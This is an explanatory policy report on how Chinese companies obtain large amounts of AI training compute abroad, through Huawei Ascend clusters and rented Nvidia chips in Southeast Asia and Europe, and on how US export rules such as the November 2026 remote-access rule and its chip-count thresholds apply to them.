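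In June 2026 Huawei announced a cloud service for renting much larger groups of chips. Converge Digest's *Huawei Cloud Unveils Agentic AI Infrastructure Stack* (2026) reports that the design supports more than 100,000 chips and up to 200 EFLOPS, or 2 × 10^20 operations a second. That is about 2,000 trillion operations a second per chip, twice the 950's speed at 8 bits. Huawei must have been counting 4-bit operations, which are mainly useful for running finished models. For training, the total would be 50 or 100 EFLOPS. The network can connect 100,000 chips, but that could be many more than Huawei has connected anywhere.

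### How many Ascend chips there are

Huawei has made many of these chips, though far fewer than its customers want. In September 2026 it said that more than 1,000 supernodes of 910C chips were in use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all of them were full-size systems of 384 chips, they would contain over 384,000 chips, enough for 38 simultaneous runs like Lantern's. The supernode count is Huawei's own and covers all locations. Nearly all of the chips are probably in China, since there is little evidence of Ascend chips abroad.

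US export controls are the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Forrester notes that they keep Huawei from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes. When Huawei approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025, it offered only its second-best chip because it could not make enough of the 910C, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026).

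Foreign buyers also have to compete with Chinese companies for Huawei's chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have bought Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and DeepSeek runs its latest models on them, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). Alibaba also has its own AI chip, the Zhenwu. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* mentions only one large Zhenwu cluster, which has 10,000 chips and is in Guangdong, in southern China.

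Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so the difference comes mostly from the number and efficiency of Huawei's chips.

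This comparison can mislead here, because Colossus 2 has several hundred thousand Nvidia chips, and 7% of its capacity is still far more than that of Lantern's 8,000 chips. Huawei is a long way from matching the biggest American clusters, but a run of 10^25 FLOP does not require a cluster that large. Huawei could supply the compute with less than 3% of the 910C supernodes it says are in use. It could send that many abroad, though the chip shortage makes it reluctant to.

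### Ascend chips outside China

As of early December 2026, several reports describe Ascend chips going abroad, but none establishes that a large group of them is running in a foreign data center.

In 2026, Huawei bid to build AI data centers for Egypt's government within 12 months, offering 2,008 Ascend chips. A training cloud would use 1,408 chips from the 950 series, and two smaller clusters for running models would use the other 600, which might be older 910B chips. Stan estimates that the whole order is equivalent to a few hundred top Nvidia chips, and says it would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips. The State Department was trying to organize a competing bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

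Egypt's 1,408 training chips would need about 206 days to perform 10^25 FLOP at 8-bit precision, or about 411 days at 16-bit. That is possible in principle, but few developers would use a cluster for that long to train one model. An order of this size would matter more as proof that Huawei can deliver abroad.

Malaysia might become a larger customer. Its government was seriously considering Huawei chips for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to the Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that the chip is the 910C and that the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia would manage the project. In September, Wang (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign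 AI cloud* that the number of chips was unclear and that nobody had announced a supplier. The number can't be found by dividing the budget by the price of a chip, because the budget covers the whole project.

In June, Huawei was still only studying the idea in Latin America. Mark Chen, the head of its cloud business there, told Patrick that the 950 family was "still in the early stages" even in China, and would not give a date. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that Huawei is trying to fit Chinese chips into existing data centers in Africa. Huawei Cloud's *Press Releases* include the August launch of an "Agentic AI Cloud" in Nigeria, which upgraded a local cloud, but the announcement does not give the type or number of chips.

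All of these cases except Nigeria concern hardware for someone else's data center or plans that Huawei has not carried out. Huawei has also begun to rent out chips that it keeps. In September it said foreign customers could start renting Ascend 950 clusters on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that the service launched on that date. Huawei says the service can recover from a failure within ten minutes and keep a training run going for 40 days, which would be just long enough for Lantern.

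IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) attributes strong demand for these clusters to geopolitics and to customers who want more than one source of chips. That sounds plausible, but we can't infer from demand where the machines are, and TechNode's report gives neither their locations nor the number of chips.

The chips that serve foreign customers may well be in China. In November, a cluster of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for foreign customers began operating in a coastal city in southern China, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post. Huawei and several other Chinese companies built the cluster for 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). Customers can use the chips over the internet, so no hardware has to leave the country.

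So "available overseas" can mean that the customer is overseas, even if the chips are in China. The chips' location matters legally because it determines the host state. If a Thai developer rents Ascend chips in Guangdong, the host state is China, and Thai data center rules do not apply to the machines. Thailand would be the host state if the chips were in Bangkok.

Huawei's earlier AI Compute Service, introduced in Hong Kong, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore in 2025, leaves similar questions open. Huawei's main example of a training customer is iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-technology company that chose Singapore as the first stop in its foreign expansion. Huawei Cloud says it helped iFLYTEK set up its training resources within two weeks, and that training then ran for 60 days without interruption.

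That is a real case of training for a customer with business abroad, but Huawei does not say where the chips were, which type they were or how many iFLYTEK used. Sixty days on 6,000 910C chips would come to about 10^25 FLOP, and on 600 chips to a tenth of that.

### How to tell installed machines from announcements

The verbs in company announcements help show what has been installed. Companies that "plan", "bid", "study" or "evaluate" have not installed anything. "Launch" is more ambiguous because Huawei uses it for both products and places, and a company can launch a cluster service in 30 countries from one building.

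A provider's own list of regions is a good check on whether a new one is open, because customers must be able to select a zone before they can buy anything there. Tencent's Johor region was listed within about three months of its announcement, while Alibaba's planned regions in Brazil and the Netherlands were still not listed after about ten months. But Alibaba says its modular method lets it set up a large AI data center in about 100 days, and it planned to more than double its modular capacity worldwide in 2026, according to TechNode. A list from July may therefore miss a substantial site that opened in November.

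The next check, which the census researchers used, is to look up which chips a provider sells in each region. A customer who selects a region can usually see the machine types for sale there and the chips they contain. A large run on the public cloud in Kuala Lumpur is unlikely if the newest chip on offer there is a V100, but possible if it is an H100 or an Ascend 950 and there are enough of them.

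The number of linked chips usually has to come from another source, such as a contract, a tender, a court case or a reporter who has seen documents. The Egyptian figures are more useful than most because Bloomberg's reporter reviewed documents giving the number of chips and their purpose, but they still describe only an offer. Better evidence that the machines exist would be a delivery, a customer who has used them, or an electricity supply of the right size. Lantern's 8,000 Nvidia chips and their servers would draw about 10 megawatts before cooling, and an Ascend cluster with the same computing power would draw more. A local utility would know about a new customer of that size, even if the owner never announced the data center.

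## Nvidia clusters that Chinese companies rent from other operators

The largest groups of AI chips that Chinese companies use abroad are almost certainly in rented clusters, not in their own-brand cloud regions. A direct comparison isn't possible without chip counts for those regions, but the best chip in Alibaba's Kuala Lumpur region in 2023 was almost certainly a V100. Internal records from one operator, Megaspeed of Singapore, list orders in 2024 and 2025 that work out to about 70,000 much faster Nvidia chips. Alibaba appears repeatedly in the same records as a customer.

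The two arrangements can overlap. Alibaba could sell time on a rented cluster to its own cloud customers, who would see only Alibaba's name. The chips Alibaba publicly offers in a region therefore don't show what it could provide to a large customer on request.

### Who buys the chips and who uses them

Megaspeed is a "neocloud", a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. It started in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, describes how it worked with Alibaba, based on what two people told the New York Times:

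1. Alibaba commits to being a customer of a regional company such as Megaspeed.
2. Megaspeed uses that commitment to raise money and buy Nvidia chips.
3. It puts the chips in data centers that other companies run.
4. Alibaba and its customers use the chips over the internet.

Megaspeed's own records support much of this account. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals worth US$13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Some of the largest approvals involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One entry from March 2025 records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems.

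That comes to about $3.4 million per system. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, paid about $3.2 million each for similar systems that July. So Alibaba seems to have advanced roughly the full price of the hardware, while Megaspeed remained the buyer. The headquarters rule required a license to supply such chips to Alibaba, even in Singapore, so it mattered which company was the buyer.

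The table shows who did what in Speedmatrix's business with Alibaba, and where an outsider could find each name.

| Role | Company | Where the name appears |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the servers | Aivres Systems, California | Megaspeed's internal records |
| Buys and operates the servers | Speedmatrix, Malaysia | Malaysian company register |
| Provides the building | YTL, Malaysia | Internal records and press reports |
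| Signs the rental contract | Apex, Singapore | Internal records |
| Uses the chips | Alibaba and possibly its customers | Anonymous accounts in the press |

Company registers record owners but generally not customers. Malaysian filings name Megaspeed as Speedmatrix's parent (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*), but that doesn't reveal the connection to Alibaba. The connection became easier to find on 23 November 2026, when the US government added Apex, Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and four other companies to its Entity List, a public blacklist for export licensing. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says it has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

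Apex is at least a direct subsidiary. Ownership can be much harder to trace when a parent company holds its shares through a chain of companies in several countries or through nominees. Even if every company in the chain is properly registered, the operator of the machines may not know who its customer really is.

### A third of the large data centers in four countries

In December 2026 the New York Times reported that companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The newspaper based its count on investment filings, trade records and industry research data. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the count.

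It also found that, as of the end of September, American banks, hedge funds and public pension managers had invested nearly $7.5 billion in companies that build, supply or operate data centers in the region and have relationships with China. These investments are legal.

Neither number measures how much AI computing Chinese companies use. The 29 data centers could include one with a Chinese shareholder and only American tenants, or one whose builder serves its Chinese customers at a different site. Some may hold few AI chips. But the count will miss any Chinese tenant whose name is secret, which is presumably why the newspaper says "at least". The $7.5 billion is an investment in whole companies, some of which have plenty of other business.

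Bridge Data Centres has both American and Chinese links. The American investment firm Bain Capital helped establish it in 2017, and in 2022 it opened a facility in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Last year it raised about $2.8 billion from international banks, including JPMorgan and Citigroup. Fortune (2026) describes it as a Bain-backed company with data centers in India, Malaysia and Thailand, while the economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, calls it a China-linked operator, mainly because of ByteDance.

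Garcia Herrero measured capacity instead of counting buildings, and got a similar result. In the same four countries, 32% of working capacity is China-linked, based on known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%, so whether about 31% of the capacity is China-linked depends on who those tenants are. In Malaysia and Thailand, the China-linked share is above 45%.

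Companies that use data centers in the region rarely own them. Garcia Herrero finds that only 16% of the data centers are self-built, compared with 48% of capacity in the United States. Even a Chinese provider's own cloud region may therefore be in a building that another company owns.

Garcia Herrero cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia, so the region would supply roughly 15% of all the computing China uses. The estimate doesn't separate training from other uses.

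### Megaspeed's 70,000 chips

Megaspeed's records include the number of machines, which the regional estimates lack. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists Speedmatrix's largest orders from Aivres. The table adds up the orders for each type of chip and estimates the number of chips, assuming the standard eight in each H100 or H200 server and 72 in each GB300 unit. The prices are consistent with these sizes.

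| Chip | Units ordered | Price | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3,450 servers | $843 million | 27,600 |
| Nvidia H200 | 3,066 servers | $746 million | 24,528 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 249 racks | $940 million, with extra components | 17,928 |

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as either on 16-bit numbers. Together, the orders would equal about 97,000 H100s, enough for 12 simultaneous runs like Lantern's.

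Two of these orders appear to match computing that Alibaba rented. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers in one purchase, and Apex had a $445 million agreement involving 2,248 "computing modules". A separate $1.1 billion agreement, which The Straits Times lists among the Alibaba deals, added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, for delivery by 28 February 2026. (A petaflop here is 1,000 trillion operations a second.) A rack of 72 GB300 chips can do 72 × 2.5 = 180 petaflops, and

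249 × 180 = 44,820.

This agreement very probably refers to the 249 racks. If so, Megaspeed bought about 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to meet one customer's order. At 40% of full speed, the chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in six or seven days.

The match doesn't prove that Alibaba ever used the chips. Reuters could not establish which transactions went ahead, who used the equipment or whether anyone obtained the US export licenses that some of it may have needed. The $13.3 billion total includes loans, deposits and overlapping transactions, so it doesn't measure Megaspeed's sales. For example, one of Apex's March 2025 deposits was for 615 systems and another, of $1.52 billion, was for 440, but both amended the same agreement, and some systems may appear in both.

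There is better evidence that Alibaba was already renting something in late 2024. The records show monthly service agreements from that period of $14 million to $16 million each. If an H100 rented for about $2 an hour, $15 million would pay for roughly 10,000 H100s for a month.

In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of data center capacity over seven years, for $897 million. That could power about 77,000 chips like Lantern's. Megaspeed also recorded agreements with Bridge, Brightray Science and the Chinese data center company GDS. One operator's chips can therefore be spread across several landlords' data centers, so adding up its orders doesn't show the size of any single cluster.

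Five people told the New York Times that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor, according to Stanciuc. Their accounts and the YTL agreement make the Johor cluster one of the better-supported cases, although the number of chips there is still unknown. Malaysia has since advised its data centers not to serve the blacklisted companies.

Two of the newspaper's sources also said that people sometimes smuggled chips meant for such data centers into China. Smuggling would be different from renting the chips out in Malaysia, and the records Reuters saw do not show any hardware reaching China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

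Nvidia had reviewed where Megaspeed deployed its chips before the blacklisting, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). Such a review could establish that the chips were in Malaysia without establishing who was using them.

### ByteDance in Norway, Tencent in Indonesia

ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, rents more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway from Nscale, a British neocloud, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

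The evidence for this case is stronger than for most because it comes from company filings. But Nscale did not directly mention ByteDance in its filings for a US stock market listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Investors reading that document would have had to learn elsewhere that ByteDance owns Spring.

Nscale's Chinese business seems to be much larger than the Norwegian lease. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) says Nscale's customers include ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese companies. Tencent plans to use about 6,000 GB300 chips at Nscale's site in Indonesia, a figure that AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) attributes to sources who spoke to the Financial Times. The agreements, worth about $3 billion, are at different stages, so that total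 does not represent chips already in use.

This table estimates how long each group of chips would take to complete 10^25 FLOP if the customer had all of them in one cluster and reached 40% of their full 16-bit speed.

| Customer and operator | Chips | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, from Megaspeed | about 18,000 GB300 | 6–7 days | Internal records; the link to Alibaba is an inference and delivery is unconfirmed |
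| Alibaba, from Megaspeed | about 18,000 H200 | 16 days | The same |
| Tencent, from Nscale in Indonesia | about 6,000 GB300 | 19 days | Anonymous sources; planned |
| ByteDance, from Nscale in Norway | just over 2,000 B200 | about 2 months | Company filings |

Even the smallest of these clusters could therefore handle a large training run, although two months is a long time to tie it up.

Other leases lack a reliable public chip count. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was getting access to top Nvidia chips through Aolani. Aolani told Reuters, in a story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), that it follows all applicable export rules and aims to serve multiple companies in Asia and globally. Garcia Herrero mentions deals in Japan that are already under review but doesn't name the customers. Garcia Herrero also says the new US rules might affect ByteDance's data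 centers in Finland.

### What Chinese companies do with the chips

A developer can use the same Nvidia chips to train a large model, answer users' questions with a finished one, or choose which videos to show people. ByteDance does a great deal of video recommendation. Its Bridge facility in Malaysia opened in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until November of that year, so ByteDance probably didn't order the facility mainly for training large language models. The Norwegian cluster could serve users in Europe.

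The main evidence of training comes from anonymous sources. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models in Southeast Asia. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* says the newspaper's sources had direct knowledge and described a steady increase since April, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. TechSpot adds that the data centers are in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia and have foreign owners.

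Fudzilla's *Chinese firms get their Nvidia fix in Southeast Asia* (2025) says the main claim comes from two sources, and quotes a Singapore data center operator as saying, "You need the best chips to train the most cutting-edge models". These articles and the Irish Times article on training offshore all retell the same Financial Times report, so they shouldn't count as four separate pieces of evidence. The New York Times analysis provides some independent support, because it also says that Chinese companies train models remotely in the region.

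Company statements are less specific. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that the new US restrictions would reduce the advanced computing available to Chinese companies and slow their next AI models. This implies that renting abroad matters to model development, but Lau didn't identify a model or a data center. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of GDS, told Asia Times that US controls restrict shipments of chips but not the movement of AI data. Training abroad is therefore practical, because a company can bring the finished model home over the internet. His statement isn't evidence that any particular company has done so, and GDS has a commercial interest in these arrangements.

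The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance wanted the Aolani chips for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers around the world. That suggests it planned to use them both to train models and to run finished ones. ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

The available documents show more about capacity and money than about how the chips were used. Megaspeed's records do not identify the end users or what they ran. Nscale's filings show that Spring was a major customer, but not whether ByteDance used the chips for anything other than TikTok.

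| Claim | Company statement | Document | Anonymous source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba arranged to rent large amounts of computing | – | Megaspeed's records | New York Times |
| ByteDance rents chips in Norway | – | Nscale's filings | – |
| Chinese companies train large models abroad | Indirect, from Tencent | – | Financial Times |
| A particular named model came from a particular rented cluster | – | – | – |

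The last row matters most for deciding whether a given run was reportable. Press reports mention Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, whose many versions differ greatly in size. No public document seems to connect a specific version to a rented cluster and give the number of chips and the dates. Chinese developers have very likely trained large models on these clusters, given their need for Nvidia chips and the consistency of the reports. It is much less certain which models they trained there, or how many of the runs reached 10^25 FLOP.

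### Nvidia's limits on its customers

Nvidia can restrict rentals to Chinese companies without government action, because a neocloud that loses its supply of new chips will soon fall behind its competitors. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

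Nscale would have missed that target badly in 2025, when ByteDance's subsidiary alone provided 73% of its revenue. But it could meet the target without ending the lease by finding other customers, and Morales reports that it has since signed deals worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft. Similarly, if Selat earned $100 million from Lantern, it could keep Lantern as a customer by earning about $104 million from companies outside China.

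The effect also depends on how Nvidia defines Chinese revenue. Spring and Apex are Singapore companies, so a limit based on the customer's address would miss them, while one based on the customer's ultimate parent would count them as Chinese. To apply a limit based on the parent, Nvidia would need each operator to investigate who owns its customers, which is part of what the customer-identification proposal would have required of American providers.

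Faisal reports that later that month Nvidia also stopped some sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US government announced the remote-access rule, and removed Megaspeed from its partner network. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving some of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026).

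In late November Nvidia also said it would require overseas buyers to use software that tracks where its chips are. The software might reveal that a chip had been moved from Johor to Shanghai, but if Alibaba used the chip over the internet from Hangzhou, the software would correctly report that it was still in Johor.

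## Did the chips need a US license?

Until November 2026, whether a chip abroad needed a US export license generally depended on who received it and where, not on who used it over the internet. If a Malaysian company bought chips and kept them in Johor, Alibaba could usually use them from Hangzhou without anyone applying for a license. The remote-access rule changed this for large clusters on 19 November. But most of the chips Chinese companies now rent abroad arrived before then, so the older rules still determine whether those chips got there legally.

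### How American rules apply to a chip made in Taiwan

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology. A company may need a license for any of these:

- an export, which sends an item out of the United States
- a reexport, which sends it from one foreign country to another
- an in-country transfer, which changes who uses the item, or what for, within one foreign country.

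A Californian company that ships a server to Malaysia is exporting it. If the buyer then sells the server to another company in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer, even if the server stays in the same rack.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. The chips are still subject to the EAR because of the foreign direct product rule. This rule covers a foreign-made product if the product itself, or the essential equipment in the factory it comes from, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Almost all advanced chip factories depend on American machines, and almost all chip designers depend on American software, so the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip.

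The version of the rule for AI chips applies to every destination country. That worldwide reach dates from the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 Biden administration plan to license advanced chips worldwide. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS formally rescinded most of the plan in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach. An Nvidia chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Johor is therefore subject to US rules, even though it has never been in the United States.

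Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on the type of item, the destination, the recipient and the use. The main category of advanced AI chips starts at 4,800 TPP. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, well above that threshold, while the V100s in Alibaba's Kuala Lumpur region in 2023 had about 2,000.

### The 2009 opinion that renting is not exporting

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the EAR do not cover the sale of computing power over a network, as in cloud computing. It took the same view again in 2014.

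The reasoning is that the EAR control items, and a customer who rents a server does not receive one. The customer sends data and gets results back, while the operator keeps the machine. BIS took a similar view of software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, letting a foreigner run a program on an American server was not an export, as long as the foreigner could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

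A data center could therefore sell a Chinese company any amount of time on chips that nobody could ship to it without a license. This distinction between renting out chips and shipping them makes sense if the worry is that someone will take a chip apart or install it in a missile, but much less sense for AI training, because the developer wants the finished model and can copy it home without touching the chips.

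### The headquarters rule

When BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, the controls applied to chips going to China. A Chinese company could still buy them for a data center in Singapore. On 17 November 2023, BIS's headquarters rule extended the controls to such purchases. The regulation's example is a cloud or data server provider headquartered in China with a location elsewhere, which fairly describes Alibaba Cloud in Johor.

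Suppliers need a license because the parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are headquartered in Hangzhou and Shenzhen. It doesn't matter that both are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The customer-identification proposal, by contrast, depends mostly on where a company is organized.

For about a year, some exporters were unsure whether the headquarters rule still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section of the regulations, as part of its new worldwide license. In May 2025 BIS said it would leave that rule unenforced, which made it unclear whether the older requirement still applied. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes this uncertainty as industry confusion.

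BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had applied all along, because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. There was less reason for doubt about somewhat weaker chips because the requirement for those is still in the original section, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items to Country Group* notes.

On BIS's reading, a supplier that sold H100s to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary in October 2025 without a license broke the rule, even if it thought the rule had lapsed. BIS was more lenient with data center operators, saying that "bona fide" operators who were otherwise following the regulations did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance. This relief lasts only "until further notice" and does not excuse the original seller. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license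 requirement for exports of advanced computing* draws particular attention to data centers that may have received chips without a valid license.

The headquarters rule covers chips supplied "for" a Chinese company, but it is unclear how much that word includes. Chips that a Singapore broker buys and hands to Alibaba are clearly for Alibaba. If a Malaysian operator buys chips, keeps them and rents them by the hour to any customer, they are for the operator, and the customer receives only a service. Megaspeed's deals fell between these cases. Alibaba's subsidiary appears to have advanced roughly the full price of particular systems before Megaspeed had them, so one could argue that Megaspeed bought those chips for Alibaba and merely kept the title.

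### The May 2025 guidance on training and on Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and published guidance on AI training and on Chinese chips.

The training guidance applied older controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence to cloud providers. A supplier could need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a company headquartered in China, and that the model would be used for one of those purposes. An operator could need a license for chips it already had if it used them this way. American citizens and companies could also need permission to help with the training.

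This guidance tied chip licensing to what a tenant was training, which the 2009 opinion had seemed to rule out. But whether it applied depended on the model's purpose, which a data center operator would seldom know. Lantern could have trained a commercial chatbot of any size without the guidance applying.

The guidance on Chinese chips mainly concerned Huawei. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, so anyone who supplies it with an item subject to the EAR needs a license. In 2020 BIS extended the license requirement to foreign factories that make chips for Huawei with American equipment. BIS also added more of Huawei's affiliates to the list, including many of its cloud companies.

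The Entity List restricts what others can supply to Huawei but does not prohibit anyone from renting Huawei's servers. If the list were the only restriction, a Thai developer could use Huawei Cloud in Bangkok without US permission.

BIS argued that the Ascend chips themselves are a problem:

1. They are powerful enough for the controlled category. A 910C, for example, has 800 × 16 = 12,800 TPP.
2. Their design or manufacture probably involved American technology, so they are subject to the EAR wherever they are.
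3. Somebody therefore needed a US license to make or supply them, and probably did not have one.
4. A provision called General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, sell, use or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

If all four steps are right, a data center in Cairo could violate American law by running Ascend 910C chips. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere violates US export controls, then changed this to a warning about the risks. The warning is easier to defend because the second and third steps are presumptions about how Huawei gets its chips made, which could be wrong for a particular chip. Those presumptions will also be harder to defend if Chinese factories replace their American machines.

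BIS named the 910B, 910C and 910D. The later 950 family also exceeds 4,800 TPP, and the same argument would apply to it if American technology went into it. It is less clear whether a customer who reaches an Ascend chip only over the internet "uses" it under General Prohibition Ten. The 2009 opinion suggests that such a customer gets a service and not an item.

The US government is unlikely to learn about any training run through the Ascend guidance. Huawei will not ask BIS for permission to sell its own chips, and a buyer who has accepted the legal risk has no reason to draw attention to the purchase. The guidance may put some buyers off, though Egypt and Malaysia were both considering Huawei's chips a year after BIS issued it.

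### What the remote-access rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect before the public could comment on it and that BIS may still revise it. (It refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI. An executive order prescribed this as the new term for AI, so the rule is about ordinary AI chips.)

The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 15 CFR 744.24. It requires a license from anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, anywhere in the world with "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another Country Group D:5 country or Macau. The usual allowance for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content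 does not apply, so building the chips into a Malaysian server does not remove the license requirement.

The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. Knowledge has the same broad meaning as in the customer-identification proposal, including awareness that something is highly probable. A server maker needs a license if Selat tells it that it needs 8,000 chips for Lantern, but does not need one under this provision if Selat has no Chinese customers and expects none.

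The license requirement also applies when a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. If Selat bought the chips first and found Lantern later, Selat itself, as the owner or operator, would need the license. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies to anyone who has the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale.

**Linked data centers.** The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If Lantern rented 400 H100s in each of two linked buildings, each building would supply about 6.3 million TPP, and the total of about 12.6 million would put Selat over the threshold. Selat could stay under it by disconnecting the buildings, but then Lantern could not use all the chips for one training run.

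How to count several customers is less clear. BIS's introduction refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same data center. Together they have about 15.8 million TPP, but each has only about 1.6 million. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how to total the computing power as key issues for companies to comment on. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

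BIS does not require a license for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it thinks they do not pose the same threat. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, but ByteDance could also use the same chips for training. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its customer is running, which a check on the customer's identity would not reveal.

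**License reviews.** BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese companies from large clusters abroad. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also adopted case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips going to China itself, replacing a presumption of denial. BIS could therefore let Lantern import H200s into Hangzhou but refuse to let Selat rent it the same chips in Johor, or the reverse. BIS normally keeps individual licenses confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a particular cluster has one.

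The rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to or moved within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. These reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

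According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restored earlier license requirements for several other groups of countries, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Norway, Finland and Japan are on neither list, so whether chips for a data center there need a license depends on who receives them and who gets the computing power.

### The threshold in chips

An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold corresponds to

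12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or 95 servers of eight. The number is the same for the H200.

Newer chips reach the threshold much sooner. When a chip can work on numbers of different lengths, its TPP is the highest figure that any of them gives. A GB300 can do about 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which would give 40,000 TPP. On 4-bit numbers it can do about 15,000 trillion, which gives 60,000, and that is the figure that counts:

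12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips.

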